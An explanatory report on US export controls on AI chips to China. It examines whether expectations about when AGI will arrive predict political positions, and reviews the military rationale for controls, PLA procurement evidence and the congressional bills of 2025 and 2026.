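# US factions whose views on China and AI do not follow their AGI timelines

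## What does it mean to say that AGI timelines sort US factions on China?

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and American politicians, companies and researchers have argued ever since about how tight the restrictions should be. A common explanation is that people take sides according to their *timelines*, their estimates of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions differ. According to this explanation, which this report calls the sorting thesis, people who expect AGI within a few years want to keep the chips out of China because they think the first country to build AGI will gain a lasting advantage. People who expect it decades from now, or never, want American companies to sell chips to as much of the world as possible.

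Some people don't fit this pattern. Pete Ricketts, a Republican senator from Nebraska, introduced a bill in December 2025 to write limits on chip sales to China into law. In his office's announcement, *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (2025), he argued that America leads in AI largely because it has more computing power, that computing power comes from chips, and that national security therefore requires denying them to Beijing. His argument doesn't depend on when, or whether, AGI arrives.

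On the Effective Altruism Forum, where many people discuss catastrophic risks from AI, *AlesZiegler's Quick takes* argues that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at nearly everything) is near, the world needs an immediate international pause on AI development. Rivalry between the US and China is plausibly the biggest pressure against a pause, the post says, so AlesZiegler wants to ease the chip controls. One forum post is hardly a faction, but the reasoning is coherent, and it uses a short timeline to support the policy that the sorting thesis assigns to people with long timelines.

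### Chips and licences

An AI chip is a processor that does an enormous number of calculations at the same time. Developers need these chips both to train a model and to run it for users. *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (ABC News, 2026) reports that only a few companies can make them and that the chips depend on a scarce, specialised kind of memory. These limits on supply are why a government can hope to control them. The chips in dispute here come from Nvidia, the leading American designer, and its rival AMD.

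A company that wants to sell a controlled chip to China has to apply for a licence from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Its chances depend heavily on the default that officials start from. Under a "presumption of denial", a company can apply but BIS is unlikely to say yes, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis in *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its facts.

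In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved a class of chips from a presumption of denial to the looser default. The change covers chips below set limits on processing performance and memory bandwidth, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The seller must certify that exports won't delay orders from American customers, and that shipments of the product to China and Macau won't exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test the chips before export. Chinese-owned companies that want chips for data centres outside China still face the presumption of denial.

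The rule came after three years in which the US both tightened and loosened its chip controls. The Biden administration imposed the original controls in October 2022. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with US limits, then reversed the decision three months later (Becher 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The new review policy followed five weeks later.

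Companies asked to sell 3.4 million chips to China, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026). Reuters's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) dates the approvals from December 2025 through May 2026.

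Washington has been far more willing to permit sales than the number of delivered chips suggests. The records carry the status "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress there had been "minimal exports" of H200s so far (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China*, 2026). Beijing was also limiting imports, and it let the first H200s through to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under its own import licences (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). By November, Nvidia was saying it had stopped shipping H200s to China, according to EconoTimes.

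### The case for the thesis

Chip controls leave Chinese developers short of computing power until China can build its own chip industry, which takes years. If AGI arrives during those years, the shortage might determine who gets it first. If AGI arrives long afterwards, the United States will have given up sales and handed Chinese chipmakers a protected home market for little benefit. For this reason, the International Center for Law & Economics claims in *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors* that "The Timeline Debate Is Fundamental". It describes a dispute between people who expect transformative AI in two or three years and people who expect it in a decade or more. Segal likewise argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, that AI's effect on geopolitics depends on its trajectory, and that superintelligence within three to five years would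 transform geopolitics.

Recent history supports the thesis. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, senior Biden officials came to believe that AGI was close, that it would come suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate for good. They concluded that the United States had to slow China down, and that restricting its access to chips was the obvious way to do so. Transformer describes concern about AGI as a partial motive for the export controls, a useful qualification because the first controls came a month before ChatGPT.

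The Trump advisers who reversed the policy also rejected the forecast. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, called imminent AGI a harmful distraction that events had "effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the administration's lead adviser on AI, declared in August 2025 that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to Fortune (2025), he argued that the pessimists had expected one leading model to pull away from the rest and reach AGI, but that he saw vigorous competition instead. He added that the race was dynamic and "this could change" (Axios, *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, 2025).

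Krishnan and Sacks do not see AGI as a finish line, so they define winning by who gets the customers. Krishnan told an Axios event that he measures American success by market share, according to *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*. Sacks defines victory as the point when "the world runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's". He has argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to have a reason to build its own. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly warned in December 2026 that restrictions could help the Chinese chipmaker Huawei build a protected market, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic and has long warned about China reaching powerful AI first, opposes this market-share view.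 He said at the same Axios event that selling American chips to China "is mortgaging our future as a country".

So the thesis fits the best-known names fairly well. But neither Sacks nor Krishnan gave a date in those statements, and "not imminent" is compatible with 2032. The essay *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* makes this objection, arguing that critics reject AGI within a very narrow window, then make policy as if it were certainly decades away. An adviser who expected AGI in seven years would have good reason to care who holds the chips the year before.

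### Eight worlds

The most careful treatment of the question is *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a *Foreign Affairs* essay by Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who used to build AI systems for the government. They ask three questions, each with two possible answers: whether AI progress will reach superintelligence or plateau for an extended period, whether it is hard or easy to catch up with someone else's breakthrough, and whether China is racing for the frontier or planning to copy and deploy what others invent. The answers combine into eight possible worlds, and Sullivan and Feldman give separate advice for each.

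| World | Superintelligence | Catching up | China | Advice bearing on chips and technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Yes | Hard | Racing | Tighten export controls as far as enforcement allows; consider a mutual restraint deal |
| Two | Yes | Hard | Not racing | Protect model weights, computing power and talent; give allies secure access |
| Three | Yes | Easy | Racing | Controls buy some time, unless China has its own chips, in which case they do almost nothing |
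| Four | Yes | Easy | Not racing | Use a brief lead to block rivals or build defences; spread American systems abroad |
| Five | No | Hard | Racing | Keep controls, which still slow China, without hindering sales elsewhere |
| Six | No | Hard | Not racing | Welcome partners, but keep critical elements at home |
| Seven | No | Easy | Racing | Spread American systems fast; controls help less and may backfire |
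| Eight | No | Easy | Not racing | Make American and allied systems the global default |

The advice in the last column depends more on the second question than on the first. Whether or not superintelligence is coming, Sullivan and Feldman want to guard the technology if catching up is hard, and think controls lose much of their value if it is easy. Superintelligence does raise the stakes and the urgency, and in World One it justifies the harshest controls of all. But a China hawk (someone who sees China's government as a serious adversary and wants to constrain it) could believe in World Five, where there is no superintelligence, and still follow Sullivan and Feldman's advice by supporting chip controls.

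The essay's first question is also about where AI progress is heading more than when it will get there. A person could expect it to lead to superintelligence, but not until 2060. The three answers depend partly on policy too, as the essay acknowledges, because tighter export controls make it harder for China to catch up.

People dispute the other two questions just as much. On China's intentions, *China's AI Strategy* (Rinehart, American Enterprise Institute, 2025) argues that Beijing cares far more about spreading AI through its economy than about AGI. Transformer points out that China's main AI blueprint does not mention AGI. On catching up, the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat the leading American systems on several benchmarks in July 2026. According to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), Sacks found this "concerning" and concluded that America should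 regulate AI less.

A month after the *Foreign Affairs* essay, a Brookings Institution commentary, *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), drew a much simpler lesson from it. The commentary argued that strict controls might have made sense if superintelligence was imminent and only American chips could achieve it. It attributed the tightening of controls in 2023 and the "diffusion rule" of January 2025, which the Trump administration repealed that May, to the same expectation. But it argued that scaling had "hit a wall" and leading models had become interchangeable commodities, so the case for the toughest controls no longer held.

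That premise no longer holds, because AI did not plateau in 2026 and December's models are far ahead of the ones the commentary described. Anyone who accepts its reasoning and applies it to the current facts should now lean towards strict controls.

The commentary also relied on World One and omitted World Five, where controls stay useful even though superintelligence is not expected soon. It made other arguments too, including that Chinese firms were already building strong models despite the controls, some of them on Huawei chips. Those arguments might lead a reader to keep favoring looser controls however timelines change, so the commentary is weaker evidence for the sorting thesis than its title suggests.

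### How strong a claim?

People can mean different things by the claim that AGI timelines sort US factions on China. The strongest version is that timelines *determine* positions, so knowing when someone expects AGI is enough to tell you what they want to do about China. This is almost certainly false. Sullivan and Feldman's grid shows that the inference is logically invalid, and Ricketts and AlesZiegler show people reasoning in ways it rules out.

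A more modest version of the claim is that timelines predict positions among specialists, meaning people who work on AI policy and have an actual forecast. Individual exceptions don't refute a tendency like this. Testing it properly would require a count of specialists that compares their forecasts with the policies they support. A few famous specialists would be a biased sample, because they became famous partly for holding positions at the extremes. Even among specialists, the same view of a policy can follow from both short and long timelines. The forum post *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* argued that on short timelines it is too late for chip production policy to help, and that on long timelines the winner will be whoever benefits most from AI, so the policy matters little either way. After readers objected, its author conceded that export controls probably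 would matter.

In the remaining version, timelines matter only in combination with other beliefs. Two people might both expect AGI in 2028, but one thinks its makers will be able to control it and wants America to have it first, while the other thinks they probably won't and wants everyone to stop. They disagree because of their views on alignment risk, the chance that a very capable AI pursues goals its makers did not intend and cannot correct. This version is the most plausible, but it is also the easiest to abuse, because with enough extra beliefs, timelines can be made to "explain" any position. It is informative only if its defenders name the other beliefs in advance and show that changing the timeline while holding those beliefs fixed would change the policy a person favors.

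### Two kinds of counterexample

Some counterexamples are people who want to keep chips from China for reasons that don't involve AGI arriving soon, which shows that short timelines aren't necessary for supporting chip denial. Short timelines aren't sufficient either, because other people expect AGI soon but want to sell China chips or cooperate with it.

AlesZiegler's post is especially hard to reconcile with the sorting thesis. In the post's second scenario, superintelligence stays out of reach for about a century, and AlesZiegler grants that the case for keeping chip controls is stronger there, which is the opposite of what the thesis implies.

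Wanting a deal with Beijing is not enough to make someone a counterexample of the second kind. World One combines the tightest possible export controls with a possible agreement between Washington and Beijing to hold back development. Someone who expects AGI soon and wants both is a counterexample to the claim that short timelines lead to racing, meaning aiming to reach AGI before China even at the expense of caution, but not to the claim that they lead to chip denial.

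A politician who discusses chip controls without mentioning AGI may still expect it soon. At the Senate Banking Committee's hearing on chip smuggling on 3 December 2026, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening remarks that "our national security was jeopardized". Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of boosting the company's profits at the expense of national security, according to Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Senator Pete Ricketts, promoting a bill in April 2026, called chipmaking machines "an important dual-use technology", meaning one with both civilian and military uses (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026). None of the three senators mentioned AGI in these remarks.

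Politicians pick arguments that will persuade their colleagues and voters, and "China's military will use these chips" is more likely to persuade them than "machines will soon outthink us". A senator might privately expect AGI by 2029 and never mention it. Public statements can show that a senator's argument doesn't depend on AGI, which matters because such an argument can persuade people who have never thought about AGI. Showing that the senator has long timelines takes more evidence, ideally the senator saying so. Many members of Congress probably have no view on when AGI will arrive, so the thesis can't sort them by timeline.

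## What is the military case for chip controls, and does it need AGI?

The military case for chip controls is that China's armed forces need computing power to modernise with AI, and China can't make enough advanced chips to supply it. When American companies sell chips to Chinese civilian firms, some of the benefit reaches the military, so on this argument the United States should refuse the sales.

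No step in the military case mentions AGI, and someone who expects AGI in 2100 could accept all of them. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026), a former deputy national security adviser to President Trump, told Congress that selling Nvidia's H200 to China was like selling it the propulsion systems that keep American nuclear submarines quiet. His testimony lists the military work the chips would help with, from nuclear weapons and cyber warfare to drones and precision strikes, but never uses the term AGI.

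### Controls that came before the AGI debate

In February 2015, before OpenAI existed, the Commerce Department put four Chinese supercomputing organisations on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. Officials believed that the organisations' supercomputers were helping China develop nuclear explosives. The government refused to let Intel supply processors to upgrade one of these supercomputers, Tianhe-2, then the fastest computer in the world.

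Commerce added five more Chinese organisations to the list in June 2019 because of their work on exascale computers, which do a billion billion calculations a second, and their ties to the military. It added another seven in April 2021 for supporting China's military modernisation or its weapons of mass destruction. The Trump administration also listed the telecoms company Huawei in 2019, and a year later it stopped foreign factories from using American tools to make Huawei's chips. Its officials worried about espionage, sanctions-breaking and who would build the world's phone networks.

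The October 2022 controls were much broader, covering a whole country instead of a list of names, but officials gave familiar reasons for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) cites the supercomputer listings as precedents. The bureau said China uses advanced computing to speed up military decisions, planning and logistics, to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare, radar and jamming, to improve the calculations behind nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and to monitor its own citizens. It noted China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030, but did not mention AGI or superintelligence among its reasons.

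The rule also explains why a list of names no longer seemed enough. Earlier restrictions generally applied to Americans who helped foreign weapons programmes only if they knew what their work was for. China's policy of *military-civil fusion*, which removes barriers between civilian industry and the defence sector, made it "more difficult to tell which items are made for restricted end uses".

### What China's military wants from AI

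The best public evidence comes from the Chinese military's own procurement requests. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024, and read a large subset by hand. In one request, the PLA sought a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances above 200 miles. Many requests were for tools to find American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. Others were for deepfake generators, facial and gait recognition, and software that predicts political unrest from news and social media. The PLA was particularly interested in software that helps commanders make decisions, partly because it doubts its own officers' judgement.

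The documents are strong evidence of what the PLA wants, but only weak evidence that it has these capabilities. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests experiments. None of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and her colleagues couldn't tell whether the projects worked or whether any unit adopted the results. They also couldn't see classified purchases, so the real programme may be bigger than the public one.

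The military argument for chip controls need not depend on AGI. Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure* reports that three researchers, writing in *Foreign Affairs*, described a Chinese military that is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs" and is betting on incremental gains. Such gains, like software that spots submarines a little better, are useful whether or not anyone builds AGI.

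### How much computing power the military uses

*The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, explains that American chips can reach the PLA by two routes. The PLA can buy the chips, or it can use AI models that Chinese companies trained on them.

PLA units do try to buy advanced AI chips. In May 2025 a research laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which US rules bar from China, to support electromagnetic and infrared modelling. Another request, from July 2024, was for time on a supercomputer cluster whose owner could provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. Some of these uses have little to do with AI as most people think of it. The parallel processing that makes the chips good for AI also makes them good for simulating missiles and nuclear explosions. According to a *Wall Street Journal* review described in CSIS's *Blocking China's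 Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, China's top nuclear weapons institute has repeatedly bought American graphics chips.

*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), from the corporate intelligence firm WireScreen, summarises the firm's study of more than 3,800 Chinese military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Over 540 of the records name a specific chip model, and the A100 appears in 177 of those, more than any other chip. Some of the 177 may date from before October 2022, when the US banned the A100's sale to China, but records naming restricted chips continued after each new round of controls. One cyber unit wanted its A100-class servers to run a popular password-cracking program. The largest contract, worth about $55 million, was for a 474-node cluster at the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the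 Entity List since 2015.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips, for security reasons, and that China doesn't need them to build its military. The first claim is hard to believe as a description of PLA practice, because procurement records show that units keep asking for the chips by name. The records don't show that Nvidia sold to the PLA, and WireScreen does not allege that Nvidia knew about the purchases. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* traces sales to military-linked bodies through Nvidia's Chinese partners.

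The claim that China's military doesn't *need* Nvidia is more plausible. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo said that advanced AI systems usually take at least 100,000 chips, far more than the procurement documents show, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post-Washington export controls*. *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), by the non-profit C4ADS, supports him on scale. It found Chinese universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted chips, for about $1.7 million in total, in contracts from July 2025 to mid-January 2026.

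But Rizzo's defence is awkward for a company that wants to sell more chips. If serious AI takes 100,000 chips, large legal sales are much more worrying than a few dozen smuggled chips. The US licences for H200s reportedly allow each approved Chinese company up to 100,000 units, according to James, although Beijing requires the companies to keep most of them outside mainland China.

### How short of chips China is

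Pottinger called China's lack of advanced chips the "central bottleneck" that keeps it from overtaking the United States in AI. He relied heavily on statements by Chinese experts. Lin Junyang, a leading AI scientist at Alibaba, said at a Beijing conference in January 2026 that, because of the shortage of computing power, there was at most a 20% chance that the world's top AI company would be Chinese within five years. Pottinger also cited an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and would be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. David Feith of the Hudson Institute testified in June 2026 that Huawei's newest chip still lagged behind Nvidia's H100, released in 2022.

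China also struggles to make enough advanced chips. Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that Chinese factories are doing well if even 30% of the ones they make turn out to work (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast Delivers Opening Remarks at Hearing*, 2026).

All of this is good evidence that China's AI industry is short of chips, but much weaker evidence that its military is. The Chinese government can tell its biggest companies which chips to import, so it can also give the army priority for Huawei's chips. Reuters reviewed patents and procurement notices and found that PLA affiliates were already seeking and using Huawei chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). McFaul and Bresnick acknowledge that many PLA requests require domestic technology. The Brookings commentary pointed out that the Chinese company Zhipu had built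 a capable coding model, GLM-5, entirely on Chinese chips.

If the chip shortage hurts the PLA, it probably does so mainly by holding back the civilian companies whose products the PLA uses. The military case for chip controls therefore depends heavily on how much the military gets from those companies.

### How civilian AI reaches the military

CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that almost three-quarters of the 338 organisations it studied that supply the PLA with AI were "nontraditional vendors", meaning companies that report no state ownership. These vendors won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions did.

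DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models became famous in early 2025, is the best-documented case. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* found dozens of PLA procurement documents from a six-month period that asked for tools built on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick describe some of these requests. One unit wanted DeepSeek to translate documents and analyse flight paths. Others wanted to use it to control groups of unmanned vehicles, practise cyberattacks or produce propaganda. DeepSeek had trained its models on American-designed chips.

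The House Select Committee on China also investigated DeepSeek, and reported in April 2025 that the company appeared to use tens of thousands of Nvidia chips of kinds that US rules now keep out of China. It also reported that DeepSeek sent American users' data to China through infrastructure linked to China Mobile, which the US government lists as a Chinese military company. In the committee's *House Committee Passes Legislation Protecting American Technology* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, argued that Congress must make sure advanced chips "are not fueling the Chinese Communist Party's military modernization or surveillance state". Mast linked companies to the army more directly, calling Alibaba and Tencent "Chinese military companies", according to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026). The Pentagon lists Tencent as one.

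CSET couldn't determine whether Beijing's military-civil fusion strategy had caused the growth in the PLA's civilian suppliers. Armies everywhere buy from technology companies, and the PLA might do the same without the strategy. This uncertainty hardly weakens the military case for chip controls, since a drone controller works just as well if it came from ordinary commerce.

A better objection is that DeepSeek publishes its models for anyone to download. The PLA doesn't need a military-civil fusion policy to use them, and it could also download a good model from France or California. Denying chips to Chinese companies helps only to the extent that they would otherwise have built better models than the PLA could get elsewhere.

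### Why refuse sales instead of screening buyers?

Even if the argument is right so far, the United States could still sell chips to Chinese civilians while keeping them from the military, which is roughly what the January 2026 licensing rule attempts. Mast himself has described the aim as "no Chinese military end-users", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Sale Limits to China Is Top Priority for House Chair* (2026).

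Once chips are inside China, nobody can check who uses them, because their owners can move them or rent them out. WireScreen found that the PLA's logistics force had signed a deal worth about $2.8 million to rent processing time from a commercial company. The chips stay in a civilian data centre and the military sends its computing jobs there, so customs officers have no shipment to stop. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, cites two analysts at the Center for a New American Security who found "significant verification challenges" in the January rule. McGuire went further and argued that no policy of selling AI chips to China could be permissive, enforceable and safe for national security at the same time.

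Refusing to sell doesn't keep the chips out completely either. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believes "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc for four decades through a body called CoCom. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) finds that the list of controlled goods kept growing, which weakened enforcement and tempted allies to defect, and that the Soviet Union obtained key technologies anyway.

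Leaky controls can still be worth having. WireScreen's records include failed tenders and suppliers who ran short, and its author, John Costello, concluded that the controls had "introduced friction" by making chips more expensive to get at every stage. The policy has failed if its goal is to keep all American chips from the PLA, but it has had some success if the goal is for the PLA to get fewer of them, later and at a higher price.

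### Were the controls really about AGI?

According to the Brookings commentary, Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*, thinks the real reason for the 2022 chip controls was that the National Security Council had come to see advanced chips as the key to better AI. He believes officials were worried about scaling laws, the observation that AI models get predictably better as developers train them with more data and computing power.

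According to Transformer, *WIRED* traced much of the work on the controls to a small group who had overlapped at CSET and the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became technology advisers in the White House. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes the controls as aimed at advanced AI, not at semiconductors in themselves.

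If all this is right, the rule's military language may have been partly a respectable cover for a bet on AGI, and the supposed counterexample would support the sorting thesis.

But Miller's account is about progress in AI, and a general can want better AI without believing in AGI. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, called for "as large a lead as possible" in technologies such as AI, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. His deputy, Jon Finer, later described the aim as keeping a technological advantage and the economic and military strength that comes with it (*Written Statement of Jon Finer*, 2026). The timing also fits a broader motive. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that President Biden had approved the controls by early 2022. That was well before ChatGPT and the surge of concern about AGI that followed it. Matheny's past research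 suggests that he took AGI seriously, but it doesn't show what persuaded Biden.

The beliefs of a few officials in 2022 don't determine why other people support the policy now. Oren Cass, chief economist of the conservative think tank American Compass, showed this at the same hearing as Pottinger. He opened by saying that advanced computing enables "novel military capabilities" and that America should deny it to adversaries. He then admitted that he had copied this statement word for word from the AI Action Plan, in which the Trump administration made the military case even though its AI advisers dismiss imminent AGI.

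The hawks' own rhetoric is a bigger problem for the counterexample. Pottinger called AI "*the* pivotal technology", one that will decide who leads in nearly every other technology, and said that transformational capabilities were beginning to emerge. Mast told his committee that because AI helps improve AI, "the further you get ahead, the further you get ahead". People who worry about AGI use almost the same argument to explain why a small lead could become permanent.

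Still, neither man gives a date or relies on one. Mast's points about command and control, cyber operations and autonomous weapons don't depend on his sentence about AI improving AI, and they are reason enough to refuse the sales if the rest of the argument is sound.

### Do weapons need a million chips?

A more serious objection is that the known military purchases are small. The PLA laboratory wanted sixteen H100s, and even WireScreen's largest contract would be only about 3,800 chips if each node held eight, as is common. According to Khawam, the January 2026 rule's cap would let China buy nearly 900,000 H200-class chips, which critics think is far too many. But even a cap of 100,000 would more than cover every military purchase in the public record. Limiting the national total therefore looks pointless if the worry is weapons, and makes sense only if the biggest AI models, the kind that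 take 100,000 chips to train, are decisive.

McFaul and Bresnick make the best military case for chip controls. As far as they know, China's most capable models come from commercial labs, not the government, and the PLA then adopts them. If the labs have fewer chips, their models will be weaker, and so will the military's tools. On this view, China's total supply of chips matters even if AGI never arrives.

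How much chip controls matter militarily depends on what the PLA does with the models. The laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s wanted to run DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B, which were far smaller than the best models available. Translation and document searches don't need a frontier model, and a year's delay in Chinese AI would barely affect them. But a somewhat better model might find a way into an enemy's network where a weaker one fails. The case for limiting the volume of chips is therefore much stronger for cyber warfare than for most of the other uses the PLA wants.

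Running AI takes chips too. The PLA is buying prototypes now, but a military that applied AI to every satellite image, sonar recording and intercepted message would need far more computing power than sixteen chips can provide. FDD Action, the advocacy arm of the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, argues in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. This is a reasonable worry about the future, but the procurement records don't yet show military demand near that scale.

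The military case does not need AGI, but its stricter versions assume that AI will keep improving and that each improvement will be worth a lot in a war. Someone who thought AI had stopped improving would have good reason to keep chips from PLA units but little reason to limit what all of China buys. A hawk who expects steady progress and no AGI before 2060 has reason to do both. The hawks are therefore a counterexample to the claim that only people with short timelines support chip denial, although how far they should want to go still depends on what they expect from AI.

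### What each rationale implies for the law

Someone worried about weapons should want somewhat different rules from someone worried about AGI, so the terms of the law are a clue to its purpose. The clue is imperfect, because someone who only wanted America to stay ahead in AI would choose many of the same terms as someone who expected AGI.

PLA units ask for A100s and H20s, which are weaker than the H200, so a purely military policy would set the performance limit low and keep it there. An AGI policy would depend more on the gap between China's chips and the best in the world. Khawam explains that Mast's AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill introduced in December 2025, would ban sales to China of anything more powerful than the H200. It would also ban many new chips that companies design to fall just below that line. For chips like the H200, it would give Congress 30 days to review each proposed licence,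 a procedure borrowed from arms sales.

Volume caps are the hardest chip controls to justify on military grounds. The January rule ties China's allowance to sales in the United States, which helps America keep a lead but is unrelated to what the PLA needs. In its last weeks, the Biden administration considered going much further by capping sales to countries all over the world, with a particular focus on Southeast Asia and the Gulf, according to Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024). Smuggling through those regions provides some military justification, but a worldwide cap is easier to explain if the aim is to control where frontier AI gets built.

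Under a Commerce Department rule on cloud access issued in November 2026, data centres need a licence for advanced chips that they use to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule applies to civilian companies as well as military ones, although its list of countries, those under a US arms embargo plus Macau, suggests a military aim. A PLA unit that rented sixteen chips for a week would fall below the "significant" threshold.

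A military rivalry has no obvious end date, while an AGI race might have one. In the ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra said the question is how long America can keep its advantage while China still can't make the technology itself. That time limit applies to both the military and the AGI rationales for chip controls.

| Term | Military rationale | AGI rationale | Actual terms | Closer fit |
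|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance thresholds | Low and stable, since older chips can run simulations and small models | Set by the distance from the best chips, so they can rise over time | Since January 2026, case-by-case review up to H200 class; the OVERWATCH bill would ban stronger chips | AGI, or a general lead in AI |
| Volume caps | Of little use against small military orders; useful if civilian models matter in war | Central, because total computing power limits what China can train | Shipments to China and Macau limited to half of US shipments of the same product | AGI, or a general lead in AI |
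| Named buyers | Central: military units, weapons institutes and their suppliers | Secondary, because the main concern is leading civilian labs | Entity List since before 2022; licences for the whole country since October 2022; buyer screening since January 2026 | Both |
| Cloud access | Bar military users, however little they rent | Bar large training runs, whoever the customer is | Since November 2026, a licence for "significant" computing power provided to China-headquartered companies | Mostly AGI, though the country list comes from arms embargoes |
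| Duration | As long as China is a military rival | Most important until AGI arrives or China can make its own chips | No end date in the 2022 controls; the OVERWATCH bill would fix its thresholds for at least 24 months after a required strategy report | Military for the 2022 controls; unclear for the bill |

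## How did chip controls win support from both parties in Congress?

Brian Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act on 19 December 2025, eleven days after President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to China. A month later the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which Mast chairs, approved the bill by 42 votes to 2. Mast and Trump are both Republicans, so party loyalty can't explain that vote. Shared AGI timelines probably can't explain it either, since it's doubtful that most of the 42 members who voted yes have a forecast about AGI.

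OVERWATCH is one of four bills central to the fight over chips in Congress in 2025 and 2026. Each deals with a different part of China's supply of computing power and gave members a somewhat different reason to vote yes.

### The four bills

The GAIN AI Act came first. It would have required chipmakers to give American customers a chance to buy advanced chips before selling any to China or other countries under a US arms embargo, as Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) explains. Jim Banks, a Republican senator from Indiana, led the effort, and the Senate passed the measure easily in October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Passes AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia, AMD to China* (2025). The case for it was largely that chips were scarce, so a senator who thought American start-ups were waiting too long for them could support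 it without any opinion about the Chinese army. That December, congressional leaders left it out of the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. The January 2026 licensing rule included a weaker version, which makes sellers certify that exports won't delay American orders.

Mast's OVERWATCH bill would ban exports of the strongest chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell line, with no waivers. For chips in the H200's class, the Commerce Department would have to notify the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees of licences. Congress would then have 30 days, or 60 during the summer recess, to pass a resolution blocking the sale. Otherwise, the licence could go ahead. The January version would also have cancelled every existing licence for the covered chips and frozen new ones until two weeks after the administration sent Congress an "American Artificial Intelligence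 Victory Strategy".

The bill also offers something to people who hold the market-share view. Khawam points out that it would exempt approved American cloud companies from some licensing when they install chips in friendly countries, which fits the goal of getting the world to use American technology. Republican staff were pitching the bill as a tool for the White House, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). David Sacks was not persuaded, and wrote "Correct" when he shared a social media post that called the bill an assault on presidential authority.

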